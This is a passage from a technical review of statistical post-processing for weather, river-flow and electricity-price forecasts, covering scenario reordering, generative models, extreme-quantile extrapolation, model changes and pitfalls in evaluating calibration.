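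Without reordering, the energy score was about 9% worse than with the minimum-divergence shuffle, and the variogram score was 27% to 29% worse. At 24 stations with both variables, ECC with evenly spaced quantiles, the other two shuffles and COBASE all came within about 1% of the minimum-divergence shuffle on both scores for the pattern between stations, while leaving out the reordering made them 8% to 10% worse. Using some sensible pattern thus matters much more than the choice of pattern. Flos and colleagues also found only small differences between methods in Austria and the Netherlands, although they let the shuffles draw on dates after the forecast, which a live service could not do.

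Lakatos also proposes learning the ranks. The algorithm starts from the ranks of 50 past observations, swaps two ranks at a randomly chosen station, and keeps the swap if it improves a mix of the energy and variogram scores on training data. After 50,000 attempted swaps, it applies the resulting pattern to every forecast. Versions of this method beat the minimum-divergence shuffle by 1% to 2% on the energy score and 5% to 8% on the variogram score. The success of a fixed pattern suggests that the lasting geography of the stations mattered more here than the day's weather. However, the raw forecasts came from a half-degree grid, with cells roughly 50 kilometres across, which probably made ECC perform worse.

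### Generating joint forecasts directly

Some neural networks produce complete scenarios directly, without reordering. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022) trained a network on the energy score, with random numbers among its inputs. Each new draw of random numbers gives a new scenario for all stations at once. Because the score evaluates the stations jointly, the network has to learn how the weather at different stations varies together.

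Lakatos (2025), in *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing*, added the variogram score to the training loss. The network links stations less than 50 or 100 kilometres apart, so each can use its neighbours' forecasts. For solar radiation at 18 stations in Chile, it had a significantly better energy score at 88% of daytime lead times than the strongest competitor that reordered separate forecasts. For visibility at 30 stations in central Europe, the share was 45%. Lakatos expects that training on more than the 530 available days would help.

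In *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching*, Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis (2025) forecast temperature and wind gusts up to five days ahead at 122 stations in western Europe. They start from random noise at every station and move it in 16 steps towards a plausible set of observations. A transformer, a network that passes information between all stations, sets the direction of each step.

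| Method | Energy score | Variogram score, nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble, bias removed | 21.60 | 7.72 |
| Network with normal distributions, then ECC | 18.82 | 8.14 |
| Quantile network, then ECC | 18.60 | 6.99 |
| Network that shifts and stretches each member | 18.39 | 6.61 |
| Generative network trained on the energy score | 18.36 | 7.09 |
| Flow matching | 18.13 | 6.17 |

Flow matching improved on the quantile network with ECC by 2.5% on the energy score and 12% on the variogram score. It can learn patterns that the raw ensemble lacks and produce any number of scenarios. But a simpler network that only shifts and stretches the raw members achieved about half of each gain, and it needs no reordering because it preserves the members' order. Flow matching was underdispersed at short lead times, and it learns an embedding for each station, so it needs further training before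 it can forecast for a new site.

Joint generation may not have an advantage in every task. *Assessing Diffusion and Rectified Flow Models for Multivariate Statistical Climate Downscaling* (2026) used related generative models to derive local daily temperatures and rain in the Canary Islands from coarse climate data. These models had no clear advantage on the variogram score over models that treated each variable separately.

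## Can these methods predict events more extreme than their records?

A plain quantile regression forest cannot forecast a value outside the range of its training data, and its highest quantiles are usually too low even within that range. Training the forest on forecast errors lets the predicted distribution shift with the raw forecast, and fitting a curve to the tail assigns probability to values not yet observed. Both remedies seem to help, but extreme events are so rare that few studies can show how reliable forecasts beyond the record are.

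### Why a forest stops at the record

A forest's quantiles come from the accumulated weight of past outcomes. At the largest outcome in the archive, $y_{\max}$, this weight is 1:

$$\hat F(y_{\max}\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)=1\ge\tau,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat q_\tau(x)\le y_{\max}.$$

A quantile regression forest cannot forecast a value above the highest outcome in its training data, whatever the quantile level or predictor values. If a station has never recorded more than 38 °C, a forest trained on its temperatures forecasts 38 °C at most, even when every ensemble member reaches 41 °C. The limit for a given day is often lower, because the forest uses only the training outcomes in the leaves that the day reaches.

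The highest quantiles are inaccurate even at values well below the record. Suppose 50 similar past cases have equal weight. The accumulated weight is 0.98 at the second-largest outcome and 1 at the largest, so the 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 quantiles all equal the largest outcome. If the new outcome comes from the same distribution as the 50 cases, it exceeds that value with probability 1/51, or about 2%. This is about four times the stated risk for the 0.995 quantile and 20 times that for the 0.999 quantile. Days with unusually high forecasts also share leaves with milder days, which lowers the quantiles further. Both effects probably contributed to the tree methods' weak results at the outermost quantile levels in the benchmark on American catchments.

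### What other learners do beyond the data

A forecast can go beyond the archive in two ways. The predictors can take values that never occurred before, such as a record simulated flow, or the quantile level can be so high that almost no archived cases exceed that quantile. Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022) point out in *Extremal Random Forests* that an archive of $n$ cases has, on average, $n(1-\tau)$ cases above their own $\tau$ quantile. This is less than one when $\tau$ is above $1-1/n$.

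Linear quantile regression handles new predictor values by continuing its line, which works if the true relationship stays straight. It does badly at very high levels. At most $n(1-\tau)$ cases can lie above the fitted line, so once this number is below one, none do. The total pinball loss is then

$$\sum_i \rho_\tau(y_i-q_i)=(1-\tau)\sum_i (q_i-y_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the line's value for case $i$. The level only scales the total, so the same line is best at every level above $1-1/n$. With two years of daily data, the fitted 0.999 and 0.9999 quantiles are the same line, which rests on a couple of the highest days.

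Boosted trees, unlike forests, can predict values beyond the record because they add up the contributions of many trees. If a hot air mass adds 5 degrees to a starting value of 30 and dry soil adds 4, the forecast for a day with both is 39, even if the archive has no such day and no temperature above 38. That forecast is right only if the two effects add together.

A neural network with units of the form $\max(0,z)$ extrapolates in straight lines beyond its training data, where there are no training cases to test the slopes. If a network's units level off at high inputs, its forecasts level off too. EMOS with a normal distribution can predict values beyond the record because the distribution gives some probability to every value. However, the fit depends mostly on ordinary days, and the assumed distribution determines how fast the probability falls in the tail.

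### Training on errors instead of outcomes

Taillardat and Mestre trained Météo-France's temperature forests on the errors of the ensemble mean, so the highest temperature the forests can forecast rises and falls with that mean. If the record is 38 °C and past errors reach +4 °C, an ensemble mean of 37 °C allows a forecast of up to 41 °C.

They report that this improved the average CRPS by about 7% and gave better distributions for heat waves and cold spells, but they do not show the comparison. Since the average covers all days, much of the gain probably comes from ordinary weather, where a forest trained on errors can work with a shorter archive.

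The forecast still can't exceed the ensemble mean plus the largest past error. With an ensemble mean of 37 °C, the forest in the example gives no chance of reaching 42 °C. This limit matters most in unprecedented weather, when the base model may well make unprecedented errors too.

For river flow, where errors tend to grow with the flow, a ratio works better than a difference. El Ouahabi and colleagues trained their forests for French rivers to predict the logarithm of observed over simulated flow, so the bound is a multiple of the simulated flow. If the observed flow was never more than 1.5 times the simulated flow in the training data, a simulated flow of 100 cubic metres per second allows forecasts up to 150, and one of 200 allows forecasts up to 300.

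Taillardat and Mestre did not train on errors for hourly rain because they thought choosing a value to subtract was as hard as choosing a good distribution. Training on errors can also produce negative amounts, as it did in the global river-flow study.

### A fitted tail for rain

For rain, Météo-France replaces the forest's step-shaped distribution with a smooth curve that has no upper limit, the extended generalized Pareto distribution:

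$$G(y)=P_0+(1-P_0)\left[1-\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right]^{\kappa},\qquad y\ge 0.$$

Its four parameters are:

- $P_0$, the probability of no rain, which comes directly from the forest's weights.
- $\sigma$, the scale in millimetres. Doubling it doubles every rain amount.
- $\xi$, the shape, which sets how slowly the tail falls. Near zero the tail falls exponentially, and larger values make very heavy rain more likely.
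- $\kappa$, which mainly governs light rain. With $\sigma=4$ and $\xi=0.2$, about 9% of wet periods bring less than 0.4 millimetres if $\kappa=1$, but only about 1% do if $\kappa=2$.

The formula without $P_0$ and $\kappa$ is the generalized Pareto distribution. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, shows that under mild conditions the amounts by which outcomes exceed a threshold approach this distribution as the threshold rises.

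Suppose $P_0=0.6$, $\sigma=4$ and $\kappa=1$. With $\xi=0.2$, the 0.99 quantile is 22 millimetres and the 0.999 quantile is 46. With $\xi$ near zero, they are 15 and 24. If the wettest similar case in the archive had 30 millimetres, a plain forest would return at most 30 for either quantile.

The system fits $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and $\xi$ separately for each forecast. It computes the average of the forest's quantiles and two further averages that put progressively less weight on the high ones, then solves for the parameters that reproduce all three. This is fast and avoids choosing a threshold for heavy rain, but the tail then depends partly on how much light and moderate rain fell in similar cases.

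*Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* tested how well forecasts made 51 hours ahead captured the tail of six-hour rainfall at 87 French stations from 2012 to 2015. The last column is the variance of the PIT values, scaled so that it is 1 for a calibrated forecast, higher for one that is too narrow and lower for one that is too wide.

| Method | CRPS | Scaled PIT variance |
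|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.469 | 1.06 |
| Best EMOS version | 0.422 | 1.04 |
| QRF | 0.421 | 1.00 |
| QRF with fitted tail | 0.414 | 0.96 |
| Generalized random forest | 0.413 | 0.98 |
| Generalized random forest with fitted tail | 0.413 | 0.94 |

The tail improved QRF's CRPS by less than 2% and made almost no difference to the generalized forest. The margin of error for each average is up to 0.006, so even the larger gain is barely distinguishable from noise. The fitted distributions were also slightly too wide.

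The fitted tail improved warnings of more than 15 millimetres of rain in six hours. Warning whenever the stated probability passes some threshold gives a hit rate, the share of heavy-rain events with a warning, and a false-alarm rate, the share of other periods with one. The forests with a fitted tail offered a better trade-off between the two than the plain forests did. The plain forests still beat the raw ensemble and, rather surprisingly, QRF beat EMOS, whose forecast distribution has no upper limit. There were too few cases for the study to check whether the stated probabilities of heavy rain matched observed frequencies.

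Taillardat and Mestre found a similar benefit for hourly rain. Their forecasts had a larger maximum gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate than the raw ensemble, mostly because they had more hits. The study did not include a forest without the tail, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the tail.

### Extrapolating from a high threshold

Extremal random forests, which Gnecco and colleagues introduced, use only the upper part of the distribution to estimate the tail. The method has four steps:

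1. A generalized random forest estimates the 0.8 quantile for every case in the archive.
2. For each case above its quantile, the algorithm records the excess.
3. For a new forecast, it fits a generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses by maximum likelihood, giving more weight to cases that the forest considers similar.
4. It extends the 0.8 quantile to the level $\tau$ that the user needs:

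$$q_\tau(x)=q_{0.8}(x)+\frac{\sigma(x)}{\xi(x)}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau}{0.2}\right)^{-\xi(x)}-1\right].$$

In an archive of 4,000 days, about 800 days contribute to the tail, while only about 20 lie above the 0.995 quantile.

The predicted extremes depend heavily on the shape $\xi$, which is hard to estimate. Suppose the 0.8 quantile of a river's flow is 50 cubic metres per second and $\sigma$ is 10. With $\xi=0.1$, the 0.995 quantile is 95 and the 0.9995 quantile is 132. With $\xi=0.3$, they are 117 and 218. Gnecco and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls $\xi$ towards a single value for all cases, and they recommend relatively large leaves. They choose the settings with which the Pareto distribution best fits excesses held out from training, because the pinball loss at these levels depends on very few observations.

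In simulations, extremal forests estimated extreme quantiles better than ordinary quantile forests and most earlier methods from extreme value theory. The proof of consistency assumes heavy tails, independent cases and excesses that follow the Pareto distribution exactly. The real data in the study are American wages, so it does not test the method on forecast errors.

Boosting can fit the same distribution. Gnecco and colleagues describe a method by Velthoen and colleagues that grows one series of small trees for the scale and another for the shape. Unlike the gradient of the pinball loss, the Pareto likelihood depends on how far an outcome exceeded the threshold, so each extreme case provides more information. Extremal forests did about as well as this boosting method in simulations and needed less tuning.

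Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression*, keep only the maximum of each block of cases, such as each month of daily records. Extreme value theory gives the limiting distribution of such maxima, and the method fits its location, scale and shape with forest weights. It suits records that contain only monthly or annual maxima, and a storm lasting several days usually counts only once. However, it leaves little data to fit, since ten years of daily records give only 120 monthly maxima.

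They simulated 90,000 cases with 40 predictors, took maxima over blocks of 40, and compared the errors of the estimated quantiles with those of two ordinary forests:

| Method | Mean error, level 0.99 | Mean error, level 0.9995 | Median error, level 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block maxima with forest weights | 12.4 | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| Generalized random forest | 12.8 | 71.8 | 31.7 |
| QRF | 12.5 | 68.7 | 31.1 |

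The methods performed almost equally well at the 0.99 level. At 0.9995, the ordinary forests did worse, and their mean errors were more than twice their median errors, so a minority of very bad estimates caused much of the gap.

The errors are hard to interpret, though, because a mean error of 12 is larger than most of the true 0.99 quantiles in this simulation, which lie between about 3 and 14. A likely cause of the large errors is that the algorithm uses the requested level directly for the block maxima. For 40 independent draws from one distribution, the 0.99 quantile of the maximum is the 0.99975 quantile of a single draw. A forecaster who wants the 0.995 quantile of a daily value would need the maximum's quantile at level $0.995^{40}=0.82$, and this conversion is only approximate when the predictors vary within a block.

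### Extreme quantiles of river flow

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2022), in *Hydrological post-processing for predicting extreme quantiles*, applied a similar idea to linear quantile regression in 180 American river basins. They deliberately used short records: two years to fit the river model, two to train the correction and two to test it. The method fits ordinary regression lines at a series of high but manageable levels and uses the growth of the quantiles from level to level to estimate a tail index $\gamma$. It then extrapolates from one of these levels, $\tau_0$:

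$$q_\tau(x)=\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\gamma} q_{\tau_0}(x).$$

The median $\gamma$ was about 0.2 for all three river models tested. With that value, a 0.99 quantile of 40 cubic metres per second gives a 0.9999 quantile of $40\times100^{0.2}$, or about 100. The formula assumes a heavy tail, which an earlier study of annual maxima supports for most American rivers.

At the 0.97 level, the method gave nearly the same quantiles as ordinary quantile regression. At the 0.9999 level, its extrapolated quantiles were on average 1.5 to 2 times as high as those from ordinary quantile regression. In the plotted basin, ordinary quantile regression gave almost the same flow at 0.9999 as at 0.999, as the derivation above predicts for two years of data.

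This comparison alone does not show which method is right, but ordinary regression is probably too low. Its highest line passes through two of the 730 training days. If the days were independent, a new day would rise above that line about twice in 731 days, or 27 times in 10,000, but the forecast probability is only 1 in 10,000.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous did not score the quantiles with the pinball loss because it could wrongly favour ordinary regression. If a test period contains no exceedance, each day's loss is $(1-\tau)(q-y)$, so the lower forecast always scores better. The quantiles could be checked by counting exceedances over all basins. A correct 0.9999 quantile should be exceeded about 13 times in the test's roughly 131,600 basin-days, though floods in neighbouring basins are not independent.

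### How few cases test an extreme quantile

Over ten years of daily forecasts at one site (3,650 days), outcomes should exceed a correct 0.995 quantile on about 18 days. If the days were independent, the count would usually fall between about 10 and 27 by chance. Suppose the forecast quantile is too low, so that outcomes exceed it on 0.75% of days instead of 0.5%. The expected count is then about 27, and about half the time the observed count would still look consistent with a correct forecast.

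Extreme days also come in clusters. If a typical flood keeps the river above the quantile for three days, the 18 days come from only about six floods, and the plausible range widens to roughly 6 to 33 days. The river would exceed a correctly forecast 0.9995 quantile on fewer than two days in ten years on average, and on none in about one decade out of six.

### Electricity price spikes

Electricity prices are a better test because they spike often and markets set them every hour or every few minutes. Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023), in *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, forecast five-minute prices in South Australia up to 24 hours ahead for 2018–2021. In 2021 the market allowed prices from −1,000 to 15,100 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour, but the median was 39.

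Cornell and colleagues compared linear quantile regression with forests trained on the past month, three months or year. The one-year forest had a lower pinball loss than the one-month forest at every quantile level over the whole test period, but the one-month forest did better in early 2020, when the pandemic changed the market. The forests' outer quantiles jumped up and down from one five-minute step to the next, so the team smoothed them with a one-hour moving average.

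In their summary of the results for individual models, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026, *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*) report that the forests had the lowest pinball loss at levels from 0.90 to 0.975, but that every model's intervals contained too few observations. The highest level was 0.975, and Cornell and colleagues replaced extreme spikes in the training data with the most recent normal price. The replacement improved most models between the 0.10 and 0.95 levels but made the lowest quantiles worse, because negative spikes had become common. The study is therefore evidence about moderately high prices but not about extreme spikes.

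Agrawal and O'Sullivan kept price spikes in their data. They forecast hourly day-ahead prices in Great Britain for 2025 with four models: linear quantile regression, a forest, an LSTM network, and a standard benchmark that applies quantile regression averaging to linear price models. They also used quantile regression averaging to combine the forecasts in two ways. Prices passed 200 pounds per megawatt-hour in 52 of the 8,759 hours. The coverage figures are for 90% intervals.

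| Model | CRPS (£/MWh) | Coverage, all hours | Average width (£/MWh) | Coverage, hours above £200 | Pinball loss, level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82% | 36.8 | 8% | 2.06 |
| Standard benchmark | 6.52 | 89% | 37.4 | 6% | 1.70 |
| QRF | 5.85 | 92% | 36.6 | 71% | 1.22 |
| LSTM | 5.59 | 90% | 32.5 | 12% | 1.39 |
| QRF and LSTM combined | 5.23 | 89% | 32.8 | 65% | 1.15 |
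| QRF, LSTM and benchmark combined | 5.14 | 90% | 32.8 | 65% | 1.15 |

The LSTM's CRPS was 4% better than the forest's, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 52 most expensive hours, the LSTM's intervals contained the price only 6 times, compared with 37 for the forest. Choosing hours by their outcome favours forecasts that run high (see the next section). But the forest also had a 12% lower pinball loss at the 0.95 level over all hours, so that choice does not fully explain its advantage in the upper tail. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because 52 hours from one year are a small sample and expensive hours tend to cluster.

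Agrawal and O'Sullivan's explanation is that a forest keeps every past spike in its leaves and returns it when similar conditions recur, while the network learns a smooth function that predicts closer to normal prices where data are scarce. The forest also relied much more on forecasts of wind and demand, which indicate when supply will be tight, and the network more on the price of gas. The forest is therefore better suited to predicting spikes that resemble earlier ones. It trained on the previous 364 days of prices, and the highest price in 2024 was 430 pounds, so in early 2025 it could not have forecast the 620 pounds reached later that year.

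They also tried conformal recalibration, which moves the ends of each interval by an amount estimated from recent errors. It raised the LSTM's overall coverage from 89.5% to the 90% target, but coverage in the hours above 200 pounds rose only from 12% to 19%, because it applied the same shift to every hour. Combining the LSTM with the forest raised coverage in those hours to 65% with almost no change in average width. The combination gave more weight to the forest in both tails and to the LSTM in the middle, so the intervals widened mainly in the hours when a spike was likely.

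## When does post-processing mislead?

Post-processing assumes that future forecast errors will resemble those in the archive. This assumption fails when the base model changes or when the archive contains a different kind of error from the forecasts being corrected. Users can also misjudge a correction, because good average coverage can hide days on which the intervals fail, and because sorting cases by outcome makes even a perfect probabilistic forecast look bad. Conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals to reach a stated coverage, fixes some of these problems.

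### When the base model changes

Suppose a weather model is 1.5 degrees too cold at a station, and the correction adds 1.5 degrees. The forecasting centre then releases a new version without the bias. The correction still adds 1.5 degrees, which now makes the forecasts 1.5 degrees too warm. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, coverage of the 80% interval falls to 68%.

Such changes are frequent. The German ensemble that Primo and colleagues corrected got new boundary and starting conditions in 2017 and a finer grid in May 2018, and a new model replaced it in 2021. Observations can change too, for instance when a weather service moves a thermometer from a roof to a field. A warming climate has a similar but slower effect. It should harm a forest trained on past temperatures more than one trained on forecast errors, since the raw forecast already follows most of the trend.

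After a change, the forecaster can train on the few cases from the new version or the many from the old one. The formula for choosing between local and pooled models applies, with old data in place of other sites and the shift in bias, $\delta$, in place of the spread between sites. The new cases give a better estimate than a very long old archive after about $\kappa\sigma^2/\delta^2$ independent days, with $\kappa$ and $\sigma$ as before. With $\sigma=2$ and $\delta=1.5$, that is two days for the bias and 25 for the 0.99 quantile. With $\delta=0.3$, it is 44 days for the bias and about 620 for the quantile. After a small change, the forecaster should therefore keep the old data for a long time if the learner estimates tails or many coefficients.

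### Sliding windows, long archives and re-run forecasts

Tests of the training window broadly fit this calculation. For EMOS forecasts of daily maximum wind speed in Germany, *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) found that varying the window from 20 to 50 days changed the scores by less than 1%. Rain needs longer windows because many days are dry. With a 30-day window, some coefficients in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) fluctuated unrealistically from day to day. The paper addressed this by starting each day's fit from the previous day's coefficients and stopping after a single optimisation step.

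*Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) reports that a 720-day training window was close to optimal for EMOS rain forecasts at all four airports tested. The paper's own method, which assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes, used every available day, between 1,500 and 3,000 per airport. Small neural networks can also train on a sliding window. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* describes a network retrained for each day of 2018 on the latest 40 days and made smaller to avoid overfitting.

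Sliding windows adapt with a delay. Thirty days after the change in the example above, half of a 60-day window still comes from the old version, so the correction is off by about 0.75 degrees. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review of the field, notes that forecasts corrected this way often get worse for a while after a model change. Primo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lang and colleagues in which EMOS trained on several years of data beat sliding windows, even though the weather model changed during those years.

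That seems to conflict with Primo and colleagues' own finding that EMOS did better when trained only on data since the last change. But their EMOS had about 585 days per station since the change, which is plenty for fitting a few coefficients, while Lang and colleagues compared long archives with windows of recent days. Together the two results suggest training EMOS on all the data since the last major change once there is a year or more of it, and keeping older data until then.

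Learners that need more data can train on the whole archive, with a yes-or-no predictor marking the model version, as Primo and colleagues did with their networks. A tree can then split old cases from new ones where the difference matters and pool them elsewhere. The German weather service's ModelMIX also gave cases from the newest model double weight. But the marker doesn't help on the day of the change, because the archive has no cases from the new version yet.

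Re-running the new model on past dates supplies those cases in advance. The Belgian weather service's automatic correction, described earlier, uses ECMWF's reruns for this reason. Reruns give the learner a long archive from a single model version, but they take a lot of computing with a physics-based ensemble.

*Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing* (2019) proposes an alternative that needs less computation. It treats the change as a small disturbance to the model's equations, such as a new parameter value or an extra term, and calculates how the disturbance shifts the statistics that determine the regression coefficients. The adjusted correction worked well up to four days ahead, beyond which the correction itself was no longer useful. The method suits regressions with a few coefficients, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a forest, which has no such coefficients.

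### Corrections trained on observed rain

A river correction trained in simulation mode learns how far the river model is wrong when it gets the right weather. A live forecast also contains the error of the weather forecast, which grows with lead time. Suppose the river model's own error has a standard deviation of 1 and errors in the forecast rain add an independent flow error. An 80% interval trained on observed rain then covers less and less:

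| Flow error from the rain forecast (standard deviation) | Total error | Coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1.04 | 78% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 64% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 43% |

Papacharalampous and Tyralis list 17 studies that tested post-processing in simulation mode, including the benchmark on 511 American catchments. Coverage measured in simulation mode does not carry over to flood warnings.

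The direct remedy is to train on archived river forecasts that used forecast rain, either with lead time as a predictor or with a separate model for each lead time. These archives are usually much shorter than the record of observed rain, and they mix forecasts from different versions of the weather model.

Another option is to run the river model on every member of a weather ensemble, add the river model's error distribution to each resulting flow, and average the probabilities. The spread of the members then represents the uncertainty about the rain, and the correction can still train on the long observed record. But since raw weather ensembles usually have too little spread, the intervals will probably remain too narrow unless the forecaster corrects the rain forecasts first.

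### Errors from the fitting years

The two-stage procedure trains the learner on a separate period because a base model's in-sample errors, those on the data used to fit it, are usually too small. For a linear model with $p$ coefficients fitted to $n$ independent cases, the average squared errors are

$$\text{in-sample: }\ \sigma^2\Bigl(1-\frac pn\Bigr),\qquad \text{new outcomes: }\ \sigma^2\Bigl(1+\frac pn\Bigr).$$

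The gap between a model's error on the data used to fit it and its error on new data depends on how many coefficients it has for each case. GR4J has four parameters, and 11 years contain about 4,000 days, so by this rough count its typical error is only 0.1% larger on new data. With one coefficient for every two cases, the error is 73% larger. The same count suggests that El Ouahabi and colleagues did little harm by fitting their six-parameter river model on the test years as well. Dependence between days and changes in a catchment can widen the gap.

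Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, tested whether the choice of errors matters in practice. They used 14,407 monthly business, economic and demographic series from the M4 forecasting competition, each cut to 27 years. They forecast the final year, one to twelve months ahead, with three standard base models that extrapolate a series from its own past: Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

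Zaborowski and colleagues then built predictive distributions from past errors in four ways. Two methods add quantiles of past errors to the forecast, one using the errors' absolute size and the other keeping their sign. The third is linear quantile regression on the forecast. The fourth, GARCH, lets the spread follow the size of recent errors. Each method used either in-sample errors or errors from refitting the base model every month and forecasting the next. The table shows the improvement in CRPS over the normal distributions that standard software returns for the same base models:

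| Method | Theta: in-sample | Theta: new data | Smoothing: in-sample | Smoothing: new data | ARIMA: in-sample | ARIMA: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute errors | 2.56% | 2.33% | 3.14% | 1.79% | 3.67% | 3.37% |
| Signed errors | 3.10% | 2.58% | 3.25% | 1.76% | 3.52% | 3.15% |
| Quantile regression | 4.59% | 3.48% | 0.52% | 2.30% | 4.53% | 3.91% |
| GARCH | 2.08% | 1.15% | 0.21% | 0.02% | 2.67% | 1.78% |

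In-sample errors did better in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception, quantile regression on exponential smoothing, had the largest gap, 1.78 percentage points.

Several features of the design help to explain this. The base models have few parameters for some 300 months of data, so their in-sample errors are only slightly too small. Zaborowski and colleagues also rescaled the in-sample distributions. With $s$ for the standard deviation of the in-sample errors and $s_h$ for the base model's own estimate of its forecast error $h$ months ahead, they used

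$$\tilde q_\tau = q_{0.5}+\bigl(q_\tau-q_{0.5}\bigr)\frac{s_h}{s}.$$

The in-sample errors therefore mainly determine the shape of the distribution, while the base model's formula sets its width. If the 0.9 quantile lies 2.4 above the median, $s$ is 2 and $s_{12}$ is 3, the rescaled quantile for a year ahead lies $2.4 \times 3/2 = 3.6$ above the median. Finally, as Zaborowski and colleagues acknowledge, the in-sample variants were trained on 72 more months of errors. The earliest errors on new data also came from models fitted to only six years of data, so they were probably larger than the current model's.

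The result probably does not extend to flexible base models. Suppose the base model is a random forest with one case per leaf. About 63% of its trees are trained on any given case, and those trees return that case's own outcome. The in-sample error is about 37% of the error on new data, and a nominal 80% interval built from in-sample errors covers about 36% of new outcomes. A large neural network can fit its training data even more closely, and there is no simple formula for $s_h$ that could restore the interval's width. For these models, the safe choice is to build intervals from errors on new data.

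Computing time matters most when nobody has stored past forecasts. Recreating them took roughly 200 times as long as making the current forecast (3.3 minutes instead of 1.1 seconds per series for ARIMA). A weather service that archives its forecasts doesn't need to recreate them.

### Good coverage on average, poor coverage on some days

Suppose a 90% interval covers 95% of outcomes on nine days in ten and 45% on the tenth. Its overall coverage is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.45=0.90$, as intended. If the low-coverage days are the stormy ones, the interval is unreliable when users need it most.

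Conditional calibration is stricter, requiring stated probabilities to match observed frequencies within groups of cases defined only by information available at the time of the forecast. One version, auto-calibration, groups cases by the forecast itself. Among all the occasions on which the forecast gives the same distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution. Auto-calibration guarantees a flat PIT histogram, but some forecasts with flat histograms aren't auto-calibrated, such as those of Hamill's forecaster in the earlier simulation.

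An auto-calibrated forecast can still be unreliable under conditions it doesn't take into account. The climatological forecaster in the same simulation was auto-calibrated because it always issued the same distribution, which matched the overall distribution of outcomes. But on days when the atmosphere's state $\mu$ was 2, its 90% interval covered only 63% of outcomes. Checks should therefore also group cases by information the forecast may not have used, such as season, hour, ensemble spread or wind direction.

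The basic test is to measure each group's coverage over the test years. With 100 independent cases, a correct 90% interval usually covers between 84% and 96% of them, so groups of this size reveal only large errors in coverage. Among 20 such groups, one will typically fall outside that range by chance, even if all the intervals are correct. Dependence between days widens the range.

A forecaster who doesn't know which groups to check can use a small regression tree to find them. The forecaster labels each test case 1 if the outcome fell inside the prediction interval and 0 if it didn't, then fits the tree to the labels from half of the test period. If the forecasts are conditionally calibrated, the tree's groups should have close to nominal coverage in the other half.

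Averages over sites can also mislead, because a method that is good overall can fail badly at a few places, as the pooled French forest did. Papacharalampous and colleagues partly guarded against this by measuring each catchment's distance from the target coverage before averaging, so that a catchment at 95% could not cancel one at 85%. Errors on wet and dry days within one catchment can still cancel.

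### The forecaster's dilemma

After a flood, people ask whether that day's forecasts were good. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on such days penalises good forecasters. In its simulation, the outcome is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3, and $\mu$ varies from case to case with variance 1/3. The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$, the unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, and the extremist always adds 2.5 to the mean of the perfect forecast.

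| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores better than the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes. An extreme outcome usually combines a high $\mu$ with an upward random deviation that no one could predict. Among cases with an outcome of 2, $\mu$ averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is too high by 1.17.

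Interval coverage suffers in the same way. The perfect forecaster's 90% interval covers 90% of outcomes for every value of $\mu$. Grouped by outcome, its coverage is:

| Observed outcome | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the perfect 90% interval | 99.6% | 92% | 51% | 8% |

Low outcomes give the same figures by symmetry. The selection also favors exaggerated forecasts, because false alarms go unpenalized if nobody checks the quiet days. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecast had predicted such high demand. Even if the forecasts are calibrated, looking back only at such days makes them seem too low.

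The remedy is to sort cases by the forecast, or by anything else that is known before the outcome. To put more weight on extremes, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that remain proper. One of these is the threshold-weighted CRPS,

$$\int_{r}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbb 1\{z\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

which compares probabilities only for thresholds above a high value $r$ but includes every day. Suppose floods occur on 5% of days, and an honest forecaster always states 5% while an alarmist always states 90%. On flood days alone, the alarmist has a much better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.90. Over all days the honest forecaster scores 0.05 and the alarmist 0.77.

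### High and low flows reconsidered

The American benchmark sorted its test days by observed flow. Reliability was poor at both ends, which Papacharalampous and colleagues attributed to high and low flows being harder to predict. The perfect forecaster simulated above produces the same symmetrical pattern, even though every case is equally hard to predict. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the learners fail in floods and droughts.

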